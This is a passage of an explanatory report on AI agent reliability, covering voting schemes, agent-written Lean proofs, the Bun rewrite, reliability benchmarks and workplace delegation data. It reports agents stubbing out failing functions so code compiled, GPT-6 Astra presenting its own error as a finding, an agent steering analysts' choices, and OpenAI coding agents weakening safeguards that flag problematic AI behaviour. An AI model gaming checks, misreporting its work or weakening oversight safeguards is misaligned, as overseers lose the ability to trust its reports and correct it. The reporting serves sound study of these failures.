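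If each vote is correct 99.9% of the time, requiring a lead of two votes leaves about one error per million moves and only a 35% chance of a perfect solution. Requiring a lead of three leaves about one error per billion moves and raises that chance to 99.9%. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

The calculation depends on errors being mostly independent. The model repeatedly had trouble with some positions, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers were a sign of such trouble, and discarding them made it much rarer for the first two votes on a move to both be wrong. Sinha and colleagues had gained little from majority voting in their task, perhaps because all the votes were based on the same record of past errors.

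Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one, so it cannot help with a task that the agent gets wrong every time. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, which are often the hard part of a real project.

### Two projects with automatic checks

Two projects from 2026 went well beyond puzzles. The first was a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, after reviewers found a serious gap in an earlier version and it took a year to fix the gap. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The agents wrote 13 million lines over 11 days in August.

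The proof described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had a 99.9% chance of being right and one wrong theorem invalidated the whole proof, the chance of success without checking would be about one in seven trillion. Lean rejects a faulty proof immediately, so an agent can try again before anything else depends on it. According to the paper, the finished proof contains none of the placeholders that Lean allows for unproved steps. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem.

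Even with every step checked, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic overcame this with a platform that recorded which statements depended on which, so that agents could see what to prove next. A researcher also occasionally told the agents what to prioritize.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run that used neither the platform nor the researcher. A team of 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. But they started with a good deal of help, including a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas (smaller results) proved in the first run. The second run is therefore better evidence of how well agents carry out and coordinate a plan than of how well they make one.

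The other project was a translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that Claude agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. None of the code worked at first. The Rust compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through one by one. They then used Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and eventually all of them passed.

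Two other agents reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and they caught memory bugs in code that had compiled successfully. Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which suggests that the new version of Bun was already running on users' machines.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and changing their instructions when something went wrong. For example, when asked to make the code compile, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. The code then compiled, but those functions no longer did anything. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

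These projects show that agents can complete very large tasks despite making thousands of errors. Each is a single success reported by people at Anthropic, which also owns Bun, so we can't infer from them how often such projects succeed. Both also had an exact test of the result, Lean or Bun's test suite, before the agents started. A business recommendation or a new research plan has no equivalent test.

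Reviewers can still check such work, but their value depends on which errors they miss. If a reviewer catches half the mistakes of an agent that gets 99% of steps right, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success doubles from 69 steps to 138. More reviewers help only if they catch different mistakes. If a fifth of the mistakes look correct to every reviewer, perhaps because the reviewers all run the same model, adding reviewers cannot lower the error rate below 0.2% per step or raise that task length above 346 steps.

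## Does reliability lag behind capability? Repeated tests and workplace records

An agent's work is easier to review when its failures follow a pattern. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs, but one always fails the same fifth of its tasks while the other fails a random fifth each time. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks to do themselves, but users of the second have to check everything. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that standard benchmarks don't show this difference, and that two years of rapid gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. They make the best-documented case that reliability lags behind capability.

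### Four parts of reliability

The researchers, all at Princeton University, took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | same result, similar actions and similar cost on repeated runs | five runs of every task |
| Robustness | performance when conditions change slightly | five rewordings of each instruction, a 20% chance of tool faults, changed data formats |
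| Predictability | whether the agent's confidence matches its results | the agent rates its own confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks rules, and how harmful that is | GPT-4o reads the record of each run and grades violations |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and combine several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

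Their measure of outcome consistency starts from p, the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's result is the average over all tasks. Four successes in five runs give (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures give a perfect 1, the same as five successes, because the score depends on how alike the outcomes are, not on whether the agent succeeds. Using five runs also makes agents look a little more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0 but would average 0.2, because short series are often lopsided by chance.

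How much inconsistency matters depends on whether failed runs can be discarded. An agent with p = 0.8 succeeds at least once in five runs with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, or over 99.9%, and succeeds all five times with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. The first figure matters to a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works, while the second matters to an airline, because each customer who asks for a refund gets a single run.

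### Small gains over two years

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score. They leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier than the open web does in GAIA.

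Some parts of reliability improved. Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but several still did worse on GAIA when an instruction was reworded. Consistency improved little, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions from one run to the next, but in a different order.

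Calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and its average success rate, also improved, especially in Claude models. But even a well-calibrated agent may not help users decide which results to check. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated if it succeeds on 70% of them, but its confidence can't show which results need checking. On GAIA, recent models were no better than older ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some were worse.

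The consistency result is harder to interpret because the score also rewards consistent failure. If an old model fails a task in all five runs and its successor succeeds in four, the score falls from 1 to 0.36 even though the successor is far more useful. Rabanser and colleagues saw signs of this effect on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they kept failing them. Average consistency could therefore stay flat even if agents became more likely to succeed at every task.

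One objection to measuring reliability separately is that capability will make it redundant, since a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at 100% accuracy. Current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and harder benchmarks keep replacing those that models master. Below 100%, two equally accurate agents can differ as much as the two agents with 80% success described above. That is a good reason to measure reliability separately, but it doesn't show that reliability won't improve with capability. Once an agent succeeds at a task more than half the time, each further gain in its success rate also raises its consistency score, to 0.64 at 90% success and 0.96 at 99%.

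The study has other limits, most of which the researchers list themselves. They used two benchmarks, tested each with one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools), and used an AI judge to assess safety. Where they could, they turned off the randomness in a model's choice of words, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable, for instance in a brainstorming tool. Finally, 26 airline tasks is a small sample for ranking 15 models.

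### Can METR's trend also be right?

METR's finding that 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same rate and the Princeton study's finding can both be true, though they appear to conflict. METR's trend pools all tasks of a given length and shows how soon agents reach a higher success rate on them, while the Princeton consistency score measures how success is spread over tasks and runs. Suppose one agent always passes the same four in five of the 25-minute tasks and always fails the rest, while another passes each task four times in five. Both have the same 80% horizon, but their consistency scores are 1 and 0.36.

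The two results also imply different kinds of lag. On METR's trend, agents reach 80% success a steady number of months after they reach 50%, while Rabanser and colleagues describe a gap between capability and reliability that has widened. Neither result covers the very high success rates that unsupervised work often needs. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls 50% "a low bar" and points to the lack of data at 95% or 99%.

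### OpenAI's record of delegated research

Evidence also comes from companies that use agents every day. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help, in a report subtitled "The jagged frontier". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

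Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

An AI classifier looked for evidence that each task had succeeded, and task length was an estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI did not score the results with fixed tests or time people on these tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post from OpenAI, describes an earlier version of the method. OpenAI also excluded tasks with unclear outcomes, which can noticeably affect the success rate. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

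The figures for unassisted success also leave out work that agents finished with help. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

The trend is harder to trust than the October level, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and the mix can change. Suppose agents did only monitoring, with the 79% success rate given above, and one other kind of work, with the 25% rate. If monitoring grew from a fifth of all tasks to half, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI did see notable growth in monitoring between January and August, measured by the amount of text agents produced. Changes in delegation can also lower the success rate, since people who trust an agent more may give it harder jobs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026)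 notes that stronger models and better choices about delegation could both explain the rise.

### An 80% horizon of twelve minutes?

Naam used these records, and similar ones from Google, to argue that METR's trend badly overstates what agents can do at work. Naam estimated METR horizons for new models from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. When Naam compared the same models, the estimated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The best model available anywhere on 1 September had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies horizons of only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

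A rough check on OpenAI's published rates gives a similar result. The table below applies METR's formula to the two bands of task length, using their geometric midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Month | Success, 2 to 4 hours | Success, 4 to 8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 min | 13 min |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

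The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely moves. This looks like reliability lagging behind capability in a real workplace, and it fits Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecasts predicted. But the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. A more varied mix of easy and hard tasks would also flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon, even if agents had become no less reliable at any of them.

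Naam's essay responds to the objection that ECI may not be the right measure. This objection matters most for the 26.7-hour figure, which METR never measured and which lies beyond the reliable range of its old tasks. The essay also responds to the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare each company's records with estimates for its own models.

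The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because the idea behind an experiment was wrong. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 44 minutes instead of 16, by the same rough calculation. That increase is large, but far too small to close a 33-fold gap. A fair comparison would also require data on how often researchers succeed at such tasks.

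More of the gap could come from how METR and OpenAI count human time. METR uses times from capable people who are new to the work. On METR's own software, such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, a one-hour task at OpenAI might count as 5 to 18 hours at METR. Correcting for that would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

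Naam is right that a long horizon on METR's chart doesn't mean an agent can take over equally long office jobs. The workplace records are much weaker evidence that METR's measurements are wrong, because they differ from METR's tests in the tasks, the way time is measured and the criteria for success. The criticism in Naam's title, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, applies more to people who extrapolate the charts to ordinary work than to METR, which Naam credits with working on the problem.

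### Why 65% is a failing grade at Epoch

Epoch AI tested agents on its own work without relying on an estimated horizon. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

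This 65% is not a success rate, because Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. A stricter pass-or-fail count would have been close to zero. A person may also have more than a third of the work left to do, because the missing parts may be the hardest.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who read only the write-up could have missed the mistake, much as GPT-4's persuasive notes led the consultants in 2023 to choose the wrong brand. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks that called for judgment.

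Epoch did hand over part of one job to Fable 5.1, which can produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore removed that task from the test, and removing tasks a model can already do also keeps the average score down. That level of reliability is good enough for basic charts, presumably because a person can see at a glance whether one is wrong.

### How much reliability a task needs

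Bradshaw (2026), in *AI Agent Delegation Is a Checking Problem, Not a Capability Problem*, advises people to delegate tasks that take far less effort to check than to produce. Suppose a task takes a person H hours, checking the agent's work takes c hours, and the person redoes the task after every failure. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating takes c + (1 − p)H hours on average, which saves time only if p is greater than c/H. An agent with the 46% success rate that OpenAI reported is therefore worth using on a three-hour task if checking takes less than about 83 minutes. This supports Bradshaw's advice but not quite the paper's title, because capability also matters when a more reliable agent can save time despite slower checking.

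That calculation assumes the check catches every failure. If it misses a share m of them, and each missed failure costs L hours to put right, delegation pays only when

pH > c + (1 − p)mL

If a task takes three hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and the check misses one failure in ten, the agent with 46% success is worth using as long as a missed failure wastes less than about 16 hours. At 90% success, the limit rises to 220 hours. Consistency also matters, because users who know where an agent fails can avoid those tasks or check them more carefully.

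Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, makes a similar point and would let agents work unsupervised only when the work is easy to check and mistakes are easy to undo. An agent can also limit the damage from a failure by stopping when it gets stuck. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and asks a person for help. They add that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure and a description of the conditions in which the system will operate.

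It is hard to estimate what share of failures reviewers miss, and the share may not be small even when the reviewers are experienced. In Anthropic's randomized trial *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent that favoured a randomly assigned option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so 86% is not an error rate, but it suggests that human approval of the work may add less independent judgment than it seems to.

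Errors can also reach the public before anyone finds them. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others that day, according to The Rundown AI.

OpenAI's researchers seem to find agents useful long before they are reliable. The median respondent in a survey of 101 said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, though in interviews researchers also complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. These experts can inspect a result and discard it. An agent that issues refunds by itself has no such reviewer, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that 90% success with unpredictable failures may be fine for an assistant but unacceptable for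 such an agent. Aviation regulators are far stricter, aiming for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Some failures are serious even inside an AI company. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.
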